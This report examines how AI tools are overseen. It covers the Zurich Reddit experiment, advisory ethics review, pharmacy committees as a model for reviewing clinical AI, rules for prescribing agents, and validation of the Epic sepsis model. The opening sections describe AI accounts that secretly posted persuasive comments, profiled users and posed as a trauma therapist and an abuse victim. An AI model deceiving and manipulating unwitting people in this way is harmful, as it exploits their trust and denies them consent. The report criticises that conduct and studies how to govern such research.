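Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Personalized AI comments earned one 18% of the time and generic AI comments 17%, compared with 3% for comments by humans. The gap between the two AI figures is far smaller than the statistical uncertainty in either, so profiling individuals, probably the most intrusive part of the planned design, had no measurable benefit. The comparison with humans is also uncertain because the researchers dropped posts that later disappeared, leaving 478 of 1,061.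 Munger argues that this could explain the whole effect if the most persuasive exchanges were the most likely to remain. The university later defended the project by citing its "important insights".

### How the design changed

According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had authorized "values based arguments", and the researchers switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without consulting it first. In its statements to the press, the university confirmed that the original project concerned value-based discourse but neither confirmed nor denied the switch. The claim that the researchers never took the new design back to the committee therefore rests on the account of the moderators, who had corresponded with the researchers for a month.

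It is also unclear when the researchers switched to personalization. The moderators place the switch during the experiment, but the registered plan already contained the profiling instructions, and the draft describes the three conditions as running side by side, so the researchers may well have settled on personalization before they posted anything. They later said they had used only broad demographic attributes, but The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* found that this didn't fully match the plan, which included instructions to use personal information to make arguments more persuasive.

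The researchers may not have broken any committee rule by making the change. They told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before settling the details of every study. The committee's rules of procedure, in force since February 2021, contain such a provision (University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020)). A team should apply again if, after a change, it can no longer clearly answer "no" to a checklist question that it had answered "no".

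This trigger works badly for a study that was troubling from the start. The Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022), which closely matches Zurich's current form and is probably an earlier version, includes questions on whether people will take part unknowingly and whether researchers will deceive them. For a secret chatbot experiment, both answers are already "yes". Tailoring the deception to each person doesn't change either answer, so it might not send the study back for review. A question about psychological harm could have sent it back, but the researchers themselves would have had to decide whether it did.

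If the moderators are right about the switch, the rule would explain why the committee never saw the new design. The rule is older than the project and had nothing to do with AI. A US institutional review board would have had a better chance of catching the switch, because it must approve changes before researchers make them.

### Advisory and binding review

Researchers may not start a study that a US board covers without the board's approval. An advisory committee gives only an opinion, and the researchers decide how to respond to it.

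Zurich's faculty committee is advisory. It reviews a project when the project's leaders ask, and its opinion can be positive, negative, or positive with conditions. Its rules of procedure give it no power to stop a study and no way to check whether researchers have met the conditions. Researchers have no duty to submit studies to the medical faculty's committee either, under rules that the University of Zurich (2023) adopted for it.

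Swiss law does make review compulsory for some research. According to the faculty's guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), studies of human disease, or of how the body is built and works, must go to the canton's ethics committee. That includes an experiment on how glucose affects behaviour, but usually not studies that collect only behavioural data. A researcher in Zurich therefore probably doesn't need to apply to the canton before secretly trying to change the opinions of a thousand strangers.

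Advisory review still has some force, because funders and journals may require it. In this case it also gave the researchers a credential. They quoted an approval number to the moderators and wrote in their draft that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, without mentioning the committee's advice. An outsider would reasonably have assumed they were following the committee's terms.

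### Why the review did not prevent it

One possible explanation is that the committee didn't understand what the technology would do. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva who was not involved in the review, gives this some support in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, where she admits that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. She thinks the false therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk. She would have checked that the risks were no greater than those of daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge was worth a waiver of consent. She would also have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission, much as they would ask a school before studying its pupils, and to explain the study to participants afterwards and let them withdraw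 their data.

The committee could easily have missed this too. However, objecting to secrecy or to breaking a forum's rules doesn't require understanding language models, and the committee raised both points. It also singled out the Reddit study, the only one of the four to involve AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. If its members had felt they lacked the expertise, the committee's rules allowed the chair to call in outside experts.

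A better explanation is that the committee saw much of the problem but lacked the authority to act on it. If its advice on Reddit's rules had been binding, the experiment could not have gone ahead in this form. But the committee may not have used all its influence. It could have issued a negative opinion, and the university hasn't said whether the committee considered doing so. The committee's later conduct also doesn't fit well with the idea that its warnings were simply ignored. When the moderators complained in 2025, the committee's chair replied, and the university described the risks as "minimal" and argued against suppressing publication.

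The change to the design after approval explains less. It could explain the profiling, and perhaps the false identities, but not the secrecy or the rule-breaking, because the committee had already advised against both. Even if the researchers had returned with the new design, the committee could only have advised them again.

The university later gave another reason, according to Swissinfo. It said the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the Reddit study only afterwards, when no Zurich staff or students were working on it, so responsibility lay with the researchers. But The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) described the university as their employer, and the university had confirmed that the principal investigator received a formal warning. If the later account is correct, even a university committee with binding powers might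 have struggled to enforce its decision, because a university has little power over people who no longer work there. A legal duty to seek approval, like the one for research on disease, would apply regardless of who employed them.

The researchers argued that secrecy was necessary because people who have consented to an experiment know that someone may be trying to persuade them, so their reactions can't show how they would respond to a real manipulator. That is a fair point about realism. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that OpenAI used material from the same forum but recruited testers to judge the arguments. That design can't measure the effect on people who suspect nothing. But the committee had specifically asked the researchers to justify the need for secrecy better. They might also have looked for a compromise with the moderators, who told Retraction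 Watch for its report *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, but objected to the manipulation of their members.

### What followed

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and asked to explain it to the forum. The moderators instead asked for an apology and a promise not to publish, and filed a complaint with the university. The principal investigator received a formal warning, but the committee said it had no legal power to prevent publication. On April 26 the moderators told the forum's users what had happened.

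Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. The next day the university said that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish, and that it would investigate both the study and its own review process. The researchers had at first apologized but insisted that the study was worth breaking the rules for. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology". Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling, though she had not opened a formal investigation at that point. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that by late May Reddit was doing more to verify that users were human.

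The university promised a stricter review process and said the committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Its current ethics checklist, *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), includes a question about whether a study fits the norms of the platform or community it recruits from. Researchers may still depart from a community's rules if they weigh the ethical implications and justify doing so. The university added the question sometime after the 2022 version, so it may not be a response to the Reddit case.

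Other parts of the process are no stricter. Under the 2022 checklist, a "yes" to any of the main questions made an application mandatory, whereas the 2026 form only recommends one. The University of Zurich's September 2025 guide still lets researchers decide whether a change to a group application needs another review. The university's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), from the same month, allows deception only if the expected benefit outweighs it and no other method would work. Yet under the same advice, applicants should leave out detailed scientific descriptions of their projects, which the committee would presumably need to judge whether either condition is met. The new checklist question would make a conflict with a platform's rules harder to overlook, but the committee had already noticed the Reddit experiment's conflict in 2024.

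## Pharmacy and therapeutics committees and the idea of an AI formulary

Like the Zurich committee, a hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics committee is formally advisory, since it reports to the senior medical staff. But doctors can't easily ignore it, because its decisions shape what the pharmacy stocks and what appears on the screen when a doctor orders a drug. It also checks how doctors use a new drug some months after approving it. Several groups have proposed that hospitals treat algorithms in much the same way.

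### How a committee decides on a medicine

A formulary is a list of approved medicines that a hospital or insurer maintains, with restrictions on their use. In 1965, Medicare, the US federal insurance program for older people, made formularies a condition of payment to hospitals, and the main hospital accreditor began to require an active pharmacy and therapeutics committee. *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Billstein Leber and colleagues, 2021) gives this history and sets out how the committee should work. It was written for the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), the professional body for hospital pharmacists.

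The voting members are typically doctors, pharmacists, nurses and administrators. UCSF Health in San Francisco has 15 voting members, and the hospital's Executive Medical Board appoints them for two-year terms. Under the *UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter*, they meet once a month for 85 minutes, and eight subcommittees on subjects such as cancer drugs and medication safety bring them recommendations.

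Any UCSF clinician can start a review by asking the committee to add a drug, but drug company representatives can't. Pharmacists then help prepare a monograph, which summarizes the evidence on the drug's benefits and harms in a standard format. Ciccarello and colleagues give most weight to randomized trials and to analyses that combine them, and they urge "the utmost caution" with manufacturers' dossiers. The review also covers practical hazards, such as a name that staff could confuse with another drug's, and it must include the cost.

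The committee compares the drug with those already on the list. If two drugs work equally well and are equally safe, cost can decide between them. Members of UCSF's committee discuss the request at their meeting, then have at least three days to vote electronically. Members with a conflict of interest can join the discussion if they disclose it, but under the charter they are asked not to vote.

Approval often comes with restrictions. A hospital may let only oncologists order chemotherapy, or allow drugs that paralyse muscles only in operating rooms and critical care. At UCSF, doctors who want a restricted drug for another purpose have to justify the request, as they would for a drug that isn't on the list. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend that committees study these exceptions, because frequent exceptions may mean the list is wrong.

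The committee normally carries out a medication use evaluation six to twelve months after adding a drug. UCSF's evaluation covers safety, patient outcomes, whether doctors kept to the approved criteria, and whether the drug cost what the committee expected. Ciccarello and colleagues also want committees to examine errors and near misses in their own hospital and reports of harm from other hospitals. New evidence can lead a committee to tighten the restrictions or remove the drug.

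### From drug lists to algorithms

The phrase "institutional AI formulary" appears in a heading in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026). They are worried that hospital departments choose AI tools separately, so nobody sees all the risks. They recommend appointing a Chief Health AI Officer to vet new models, run the existing ones, keep checking their performance and phase out those that do badly. A governance committee of AI experts, clinicians and patients would review systems. Under the heading, they don't describe an actual list or what an entry would contain. Their plan borrows the method of formulary review but gives no role to pharmacy and therapeutics committees, which use that method.

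An earlier proposal drew on a different part of hospital pharmacy. *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte, 2020) called for health systems to set up "algorithmic stewardship" programs with duties like those of antibiotic stewardship committees. These committees mostly deal with drugs the hospital has already approved, and they monitor how doctors prescribe antibiotics because overuse breeds resistant bacteria. The paper also defines algorithms broadly, including simple sets of rules. That seems right, since a mistake in a fixed dosing formula can hurt patients without any machine learning.

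Later writers disagree about who should be the steward. *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* treats stewardship as a new medical specialty that is ultimately accountable for how hospitals deploy AI. Mahajan and Bates (2025), in *Clinical artificial intelligence*, consider a new physician role and compare its emergence to radiology's growth out of imaging technology. Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, would give the work to hospital units that adapt existing quality-control methods.

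"Algorithmovigilance" is narrower and covers algorithms already in use. Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher, modelled the word on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for harmful effects. He recalled in Healthcare Innovation's *Does healthcare need an algorithmovigilance movement* that the idea came up at a research meeting in Portland, when someone asked how hospitals would deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning. Embí (2024) defines algorithmovigilance as the methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. His original 2021 commentary focused particularly on bias, according to Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021).

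### What transfers well

Restricted indications are probably the most useful feature of drug formularies to borrow for AI. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a tool trained on patients with Crohn's disease that gives an inaccurate answer when a doctor uses it on someone with ulcerative colitis, a closely related bowel condition. They want developers to build in limits that prevent this. A hospital could add its own limits, as it does for drugs, by approving the tool for one clinic and making it unavailable in the record system everywhere else.

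Formulary review also requires a comparison with the alternatives. For an AI tool, the hospital needs to know whether it beats the current method, which might be a printed table and an experienced pharmacist, while a vendor would rather the committee consider only whether the tool is accurate. During a drug shortage, the committee designates substitutes so that doctors know what to prescribe. A hospital that had done this for its AI tools could switch one off at any hour, and staff would know what to use instead. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, warn that disabling a faulty system without trying to correct it can disrupt the clinical work that depends on it.

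Pharmacy and therapeutics committees review whole classes of drugs at regular intervals and routinely drop some products, even without a scandal. An institutional review board has no power to withdraw an AI tool once it is in ordinary use.

Ward pharmacists, who check whether doctors are using drugs appropriately for individual patients, matter as much as the formulary. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that hospitals build a similar capacity for AI. This would catch misuse that no committee could foresee, such as a doctor misreading a risk score. Hospitals already employ clinical pharmacists, but many would have to hire or train people to do the equivalent work for algorithms, which would be expensive.

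### Where drugs and models differ

A committee can approve something it can't fully explain if there is good evidence of what it does. Balendran and colleagues point out that doctors also prescribe drugs whose mechanisms remain poorly understood, so the frequent objection that nobody can explain how an AI model reaches its answers doesn't identify an important difference between AI and drugs. The more serious differences affect whether evidence of what an AI model does applies to the hospital and whether it will still apply next year.

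A tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, and according to Balendran and colleagues, differences in how patients respond to it come mainly from the patients themselves. An AI model's performance also depends on the working environment, the clinical routine and the other software it connects to, so it can do well in one hospital and badly in another with similar patients. This problem became prominent with the Epic sepsis model, the subject of the next section.

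This contrast has limits, because hospitals can be surprised by drugs too. Drug trials rarely include more than about 3,000 people and tend to leave out patients with several illnesses. But Ciccarello and colleagues treat a hospital's own data as a helpful addition to the published evidence on a drug, whereas local data are essential for judging a model.

Next year's batch of a drug should contain the same active ingredient as this year's, but a software vendor can change a model and keep the name. Formulary committees have rules for products that are nearly the same. A hospital can usually switch to a generic drug without a committee vote if the FDA has found it equivalent to the original. A biosimilar, a very close but not identical copy of a biological drug, should go to the committee. A model update is more like a biosimilar, except that it may arrive without any regulator having found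 that the differences are clinically unimportant.

Even a fixed version of an AI tool can perform worse because of dataset shift, for example after a hospital changes its records system, whereas most drugs are unaffected by such changes. Antibiotics are a partial exception, since they can lose their effect as bacteria become resistant. Antibiotic stewardship is a better model for AI than ordinary drug review because its practitioners already expect an approved product to become less effective.

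Evidence about drugs also applies more readily across hospitals than evidence about AI tools. A committee can often rely on large randomized drug trials from other hospitals, but Balendran and colleagues note that a significant number of FDA-authorized AI devices have not been validated at more than one site, and that even more have not been tested prospectively. For AI tools that help doctors manage older patients' medicines, *Artificial intelligence–driven risk prediction of polypharmacy in older adults* (2026) reports mainly better processes, such as more efficient medication reviews, and no definitive improvement in patients' health. Developers could narrow this gap by running more trials, but even a good trial would test only one version in the hospitals that took part, so a committee elsewhere would still need to check the tool locally.

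Drug harms have established reporting channels. Doctors, patients and manufacturers can report a suspected reaction to the FDA's MedWatch program, and Europe has a similar database. Shared vocabularies let analysts combine reports from different places, and regulators can respond by changing a drug's label or removing it from the market. Balendran and colleagues found nothing as developed for AI in health care, and they think MedWatch may not be enough for systems that change. A system's automatic logs may omit the clinical situation in which an error happened, and general databases of AI incidents aren't designed for hospitals. Reporting is also harder because a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation signs the order, so the mistake may later look like the doctor's own.

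To find out whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors sometimes stop it and then give it again, which can be dangerous. To investigate a model's error, engineers can rerun the case as often as they like without involving the patient, if the hospital has kept the inputs and can still get the version that produced the error.

### A dosing tool in a drug-review file

Suppose a vendor sells an AI tool that suggests doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. The tool reads a patient's weight, kidney function and drug levels from the hospital record. The example is invented, but the fields below are based on the kinds of information that Ciccarello and colleagues and UCSF Health expect in a drug review.

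| Field in the file | Answer for the dosing tool | Is it useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, strength and form | Product name and version number | Only while the version stays the same |
| Approved use | The patients it is meant for, and its FDA status | Yes |
| Evidence of benefit | Accuracy at two university hospitals | Partly, because this hospital may get different results |
| Adverse effects and their frequency | Doses that are too high or too low, at an unknown rate | No |
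| Preparation and administration | Nothing to mix or inject | No |
| Names that staff may confuse | Nothing relevant | No |
| Alternatives | Pharmacists' current method, a dosing table or a rival product | Yes |
| Cost | The licence, installation and staff time for checking doses | Yes |
| Restrictions | Adults only, no dialysis patients, and a pharmacist confirms each dose | Yes |
| Use evaluation | Review after 6 to 12 months | Partly, because the tool may change in the second month |

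When a pharmacy and therapeutics committee uses its drug file to review an AI dosing tool, an empty field for confusing names does no harm. An empty field for adverse effects does, because the committee is supposed to weigh harm against benefit. The preparation field could be useful if someone rewrote it for software, since a dosing tool can be dangerous if the hospital supplies it with the wrong data, just as a drug can be dangerous if a nurse dilutes it wrongly. For example, the drug file has no place to mention that laboratory results reach the record a day late, which would make the tool calculate today's dose from yesterday's kidney function.

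The file also doesn't record how accurate the tool is on the hospital's own patients, what it does when a test result is missing, or who can switch it off. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* (2026) recommends settling several such points before deployment, including baseline performance, the thresholds that trigger an alert, the people responsible and the criteria for returning to an earlier version. It would be fairly easy to add a page on these points to the monograph, but harder to produce the answers. For a drug, the manufacturer and outside researchers have usually done most of that work.

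### How close real committees are to reviewing AI

No hospital appears to have published an account of its pharmacy and therapeutics committee reviewing AI tools in general, and no study appears to have measured whether formulary-style review reduces harm from AI. The case for an AI formulary is therefore an argument by analogy from experience with drugs.

Most AI would not reach these committees under their current rules for what they review. UCSF Health's *Formulary management* lists the proposals that go to the committee, and all of them involve the use of medications. At the University of Toledo Medical Center, the committee's policies cover drugs, nutritional supplements and nutraceuticals. A program that reads X-rays would go to neither committee. This isn't a failure by the committees, because nobody has given them that task.

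A dosing tool is different, since Ciccarello and colleagues include "decision-support tools" in their definition of a formulary and expect hospitals to have a process for overseeing drug pumps and the software that limits dosing errors. UCSF's committee already approves updates to the drug libraries in its smart pumps. But the charter gives these updates as an example of items for the consent agenda, which is for routine matters that shouldn't need discussion. That may be sensible for a revised table of dose limits, which a pharmacist can read line by line. A new version of a model could look just as routine, but nobody could check it that way.

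If a committee approved a dosing tool using its standard form and missed the tool's poor local accuracy, there would be good reason to call the blind spot inherited, because the form predates the committee's work on AI and has no field for local accuracy. This is still a prediction. No such case has been documented, so there is no evidence that another reviewer would have caught the problem.

Even with a better form, a committee might lack the expertise to review AI. Ciccarello and colleagues mention informatics specialists only as possible supporting members of the committee, though they want people with such expertise involved in managing the formulary. In *Beyond the Dispensary* (2026), a study of pharmacists' views, nearly all the participants considered AI relevant to their work, but they rated their own capability lower. ASHP's position, set out in a 2025 statement by Bastow, Greszler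 and colleagues, is that pharmacists should lead the validation of AI tools, according to HCN's summary, *ASHP Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacy*. The same summary reports that 37% of health systems are ready to do this. A subcommittee would be the obvious remedy, since committees already use them for subjects that most members don't know well.

Another difficulty is that many committees that used to serve single hospitals now cover whole health systems, as Vizient's *Beyond the formulary* (2025) describes. This saves effort and reduces unnecessary differences in treatment when the committees review drugs, but it could be a step backwards for AI, because a central committee might approve a model for ten hospitals using data from one. It would be better to approve the product centrally but require it to pass a local test at each hospital before it is switched on there.

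### Agents that write prescriptions

The dosing tool only makes suggestions, but an AI agent could draft the order itself. In August 2026, three researchers at a hospital in Costa Rica proposed rules for such systems in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026). They argue that pharmacists should govern these systems, and that hospitals can use existing bodies such as pharmacy and therapeutics committees instead of creating a special AI committee.

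Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues discuss two experimental systems. AMIE did better than primary care doctors on the harder questions in a medication test based on US and British national formularies. MIRA worked inside a simulated record system, where it ordered tests, prescribed drugs and decided whether to admit or discharge patients. Its evaluators found three duplicated treatments and judged all of them clinically reasonable. Its least accurate prescription field was the route by which the drug is given, such as by mouth or into a vein. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues accept these results as evidence of technical ability, but not of safety in a particular hospital, where the recommended drug may be out of stock or the local protocol may differ.

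The framework sorts an agent's functions by risk. Summarizing a patient's medication history or pointing out a possible duplicate is lower-risk. Starting a treatment, changing a dose, choosing an antibiotic, substituting one drug for another or stopping a drug needs approval from both a pharmacist and the prescriber. The rules are strictest for treatments such as insulin, opioids and chemotherapy, which an agent should never start, stop or substantially change by itself. Before anyone acts on a recommendation, the system should disclose the data it used and any missing information that could change the answer. If critical information is missing, the system should ask for it instead of recommending a treatment.

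The hospital would record the version of the system, its original recommendation, the final decision and the person responsible. Pharmacists would see performance data and incident reports, and could restrict or halt a function. This would fill several of the gaps in the vancomycin file. Recording the original recommendation would also help the hospital tell the system's mistakes from the doctor's.

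The framework's main weakness is the amount of checking it requires. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues recognize that a busy pharmacist may approve recommendations without really examining them, and that an agent may create more work than it saves. They want hospitals to assess the workload first and provide enough staff, which is good advice, but a poor hospital may be unable to follow it. They also describe the framework as a proposal that has not been validated prospectively. It includes useful measures, among them the prescribing errors that pharmacists intercept, how often they override the system and what happens to patients.

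An agent like MIRA creates a further problem for any committee organized around drugs. The committee could forbid the agent to prescribe opioids but would have no authority over its decision to send a patient home. A hospital could divide review of the agent's functions among several committees, but someone would still have to review how those functions work together, since a prescription may be safe only if the patient stays in hospital for monitoring.

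## A sepsis prediction model in hospitals

A hospital's drug committee would be the obvious reviewer for a new dosing tool, but the Epic Sepsis Model had no obvious reviewer. Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, offered the model as part of the records platform that hospitals already used. A Colorado health system had licensed it by 2017. By 2021 some 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it, although there was almost no independent evidence of how well it worked.

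Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss cases. Epic built its model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model combines vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other data into a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The first version had static coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so it was a locked model.

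### Software from an existing vendor

When a hospital buys from an unfamiliar company, it has to sign a contract, and somebody will probably ask for evidence. Fewer people have a reason to ask when the hospital's records vendor offers another feature. The sepsis model was also outside what institutional review boards usually oversee, because its alerts were part of ordinary care, and the FDA had not reviewed it.

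Review boards did see studies of the model. For *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), Bennett, Russell and colleagues obtained their university board's approval to analyse the model's old scores from five Colorado hospitals.

The Colorado study was almost the only outside evidence a hospital could have read in 2019, though one of its authors worked for Epic. It covered 8,206 hospitalizations from 2017 and measured the model's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score, and 44% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

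Those results look respectable, but the same short paper reported that the model typically reached its alert threshold seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues acknowledged that the hospitals' existing program might already have identified some of these patients.

*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that, according to Epic, its customer website also gave accuracy figures and information on training, and administrators could see the full formula. So the model was less secret than critics sometimes suggested, but reviewers who used this material were relying on the vendor's tests.

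### The University of Michigan's validation

In June 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* how the model had performed on 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations yet missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and in results Epic had reported with other health systems.

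According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan had adopted it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have made the model miss even more cases. Changing the threshold would not have affected the AUC.

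Epic had a better point about the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, since alerts might have helped some of them. But the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in total, about 38 for each of these patients, and the study could not show that doctors would have acted on the alerts.

Much of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from how each side defined sepsis and dated its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team also used clinical criteria, and ignored scores that rose only after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

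In a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospitals, the model's AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). It fell to 0.62 when the researchers counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was partly reflecting doctors' own suspicions, since its inputs included the tests and treatments they ordered. A reviewer who read only the first figure might have approved the model without learning that it gave almost no early warning.

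### What an alert is worth

The share of alerts that are correct is called the positive predictive value. It depends on sensitivity (the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags), specificity (the share of other patients whom it leaves alone) and prevalence (the share of all patients who have sepsis):

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

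Among 1,000 patients like those in Michigan, 70 have sepsis, and the model flags 33% of them, or about 23. It flags 180 patients in all, so 157 of the alerts are false alarms and about 13% are correct. (The study's figure of 12% comes from the unrounded counts.) Since 157 of the 930 patients without sepsis set off an alert, the specificity is about 83%.

If prevalence halves while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 35 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model flags about 12 of them. It also flags about 163 of the other 965. The positive predictive value drops to about 7%.

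Hospital staff would have trouble noticing this because the total number of alerts only falls from 180 to about 175 and the software hasn't changed. Even a complete and accurate approval file would give the old figure of 13%, because it describes the patients in the original test. To learn the new figure, someone has to keep checking how many flagged patients turn out to have sepsis.

The same arithmetic matters when one hospital relies on another's results. In the Colorado study, 18% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, and the published figures imply a specificity of about 81%. A reviewer could have calculated in 2019 that if the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity at a hospital where 7% of patients had sepsis, about 21% of its alerts would be correct, less than half the Colorado figure.

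Sensitivity and specificity can change too, even without a dramatic event. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a different sepsis model, trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 typical patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 would have sepsis. The model would miss one more of them than its earlier performance suggested, and would raise seven more false alarms among the other 89.

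### The alerts in April 2020

Michigan's clinical AI committee, which Singh chaired, stopped the hospital's sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported more alerts than they could handle. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) present this as an extreme case of dataset shift. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model had learned from earlier patients.

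The nurses were right about the number of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

It is less certain that the alerts had become less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. A fall in the prevalence of sepsis can't explain the surge by itself, since it slightly reduces the number of alerts in the worked example. Some patients were probably setting off alerts because they were very ill, and others because COVID-19 resembled sepsis in the data the model used. The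 pause was sensible in either case, because staff had little time to answer even correct alerts and the hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis.

Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee had decommissioned the model, but Michigan resumed using the first version for live alerts before switching to the second in late 2024.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version uses an international clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients.

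The best evidence on the updated model comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site. It also did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, where the old version was weakest.

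| | Colorado, 2017 | Michigan, 2018–19 | Four health systems, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | First | First | Second |
| Patients with sepsis | 18% | 7% | 2–6% |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 66% | 33% | 60% (fixed by the researchers) |
| Correct alerts | 44% | 12% | 13–26% |

The studies defined sepsis differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. But the last column shows that even a much better model can produce mostly false alarms when sepsis is rare. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC of the four, 0.92, but only 20% of its alerts were correct, because fewer than 2% of its patients had sepsis. In Oregon the AUC was 0.85 and 26% of alerts were correct. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case they catch that will develop within 12 hours.

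Local training also makes one hospital's settings a poor guide for another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. The new version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. This excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan from the study, so the published accuracy does not cover them.

Reviews of the published evidence are still unfavorable to Epic, partly because they lag behind its software. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a meta-analysis that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic correctly objected that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. But in August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first sepsis model, compared with 95 using the second.

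Wong, Currey and colleagues did not test whether the second version saves lives. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports 18% lower mortality after a New Jersey health system sent alerts from a different Epic model, a general deterioration score, straight to emergency teams. The benefit may depend as much on who responds to an alert as on the model that produces it.

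### Failure of review and success of monitoring

Hospitals that turned on the first version without testing it locally failed at review, and they can't put all the blame on Epic. The company said the model should be tuned before real-world use, Fierce Healthcare reported. An Epic hospital could have run the model for a few months without showing doctors the scores, then compared the scores with what happened to the patients. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this for any new clinical setting. But many hospitals don't have people who can do the analysis, so the advice to tune the model first was not much help to them.

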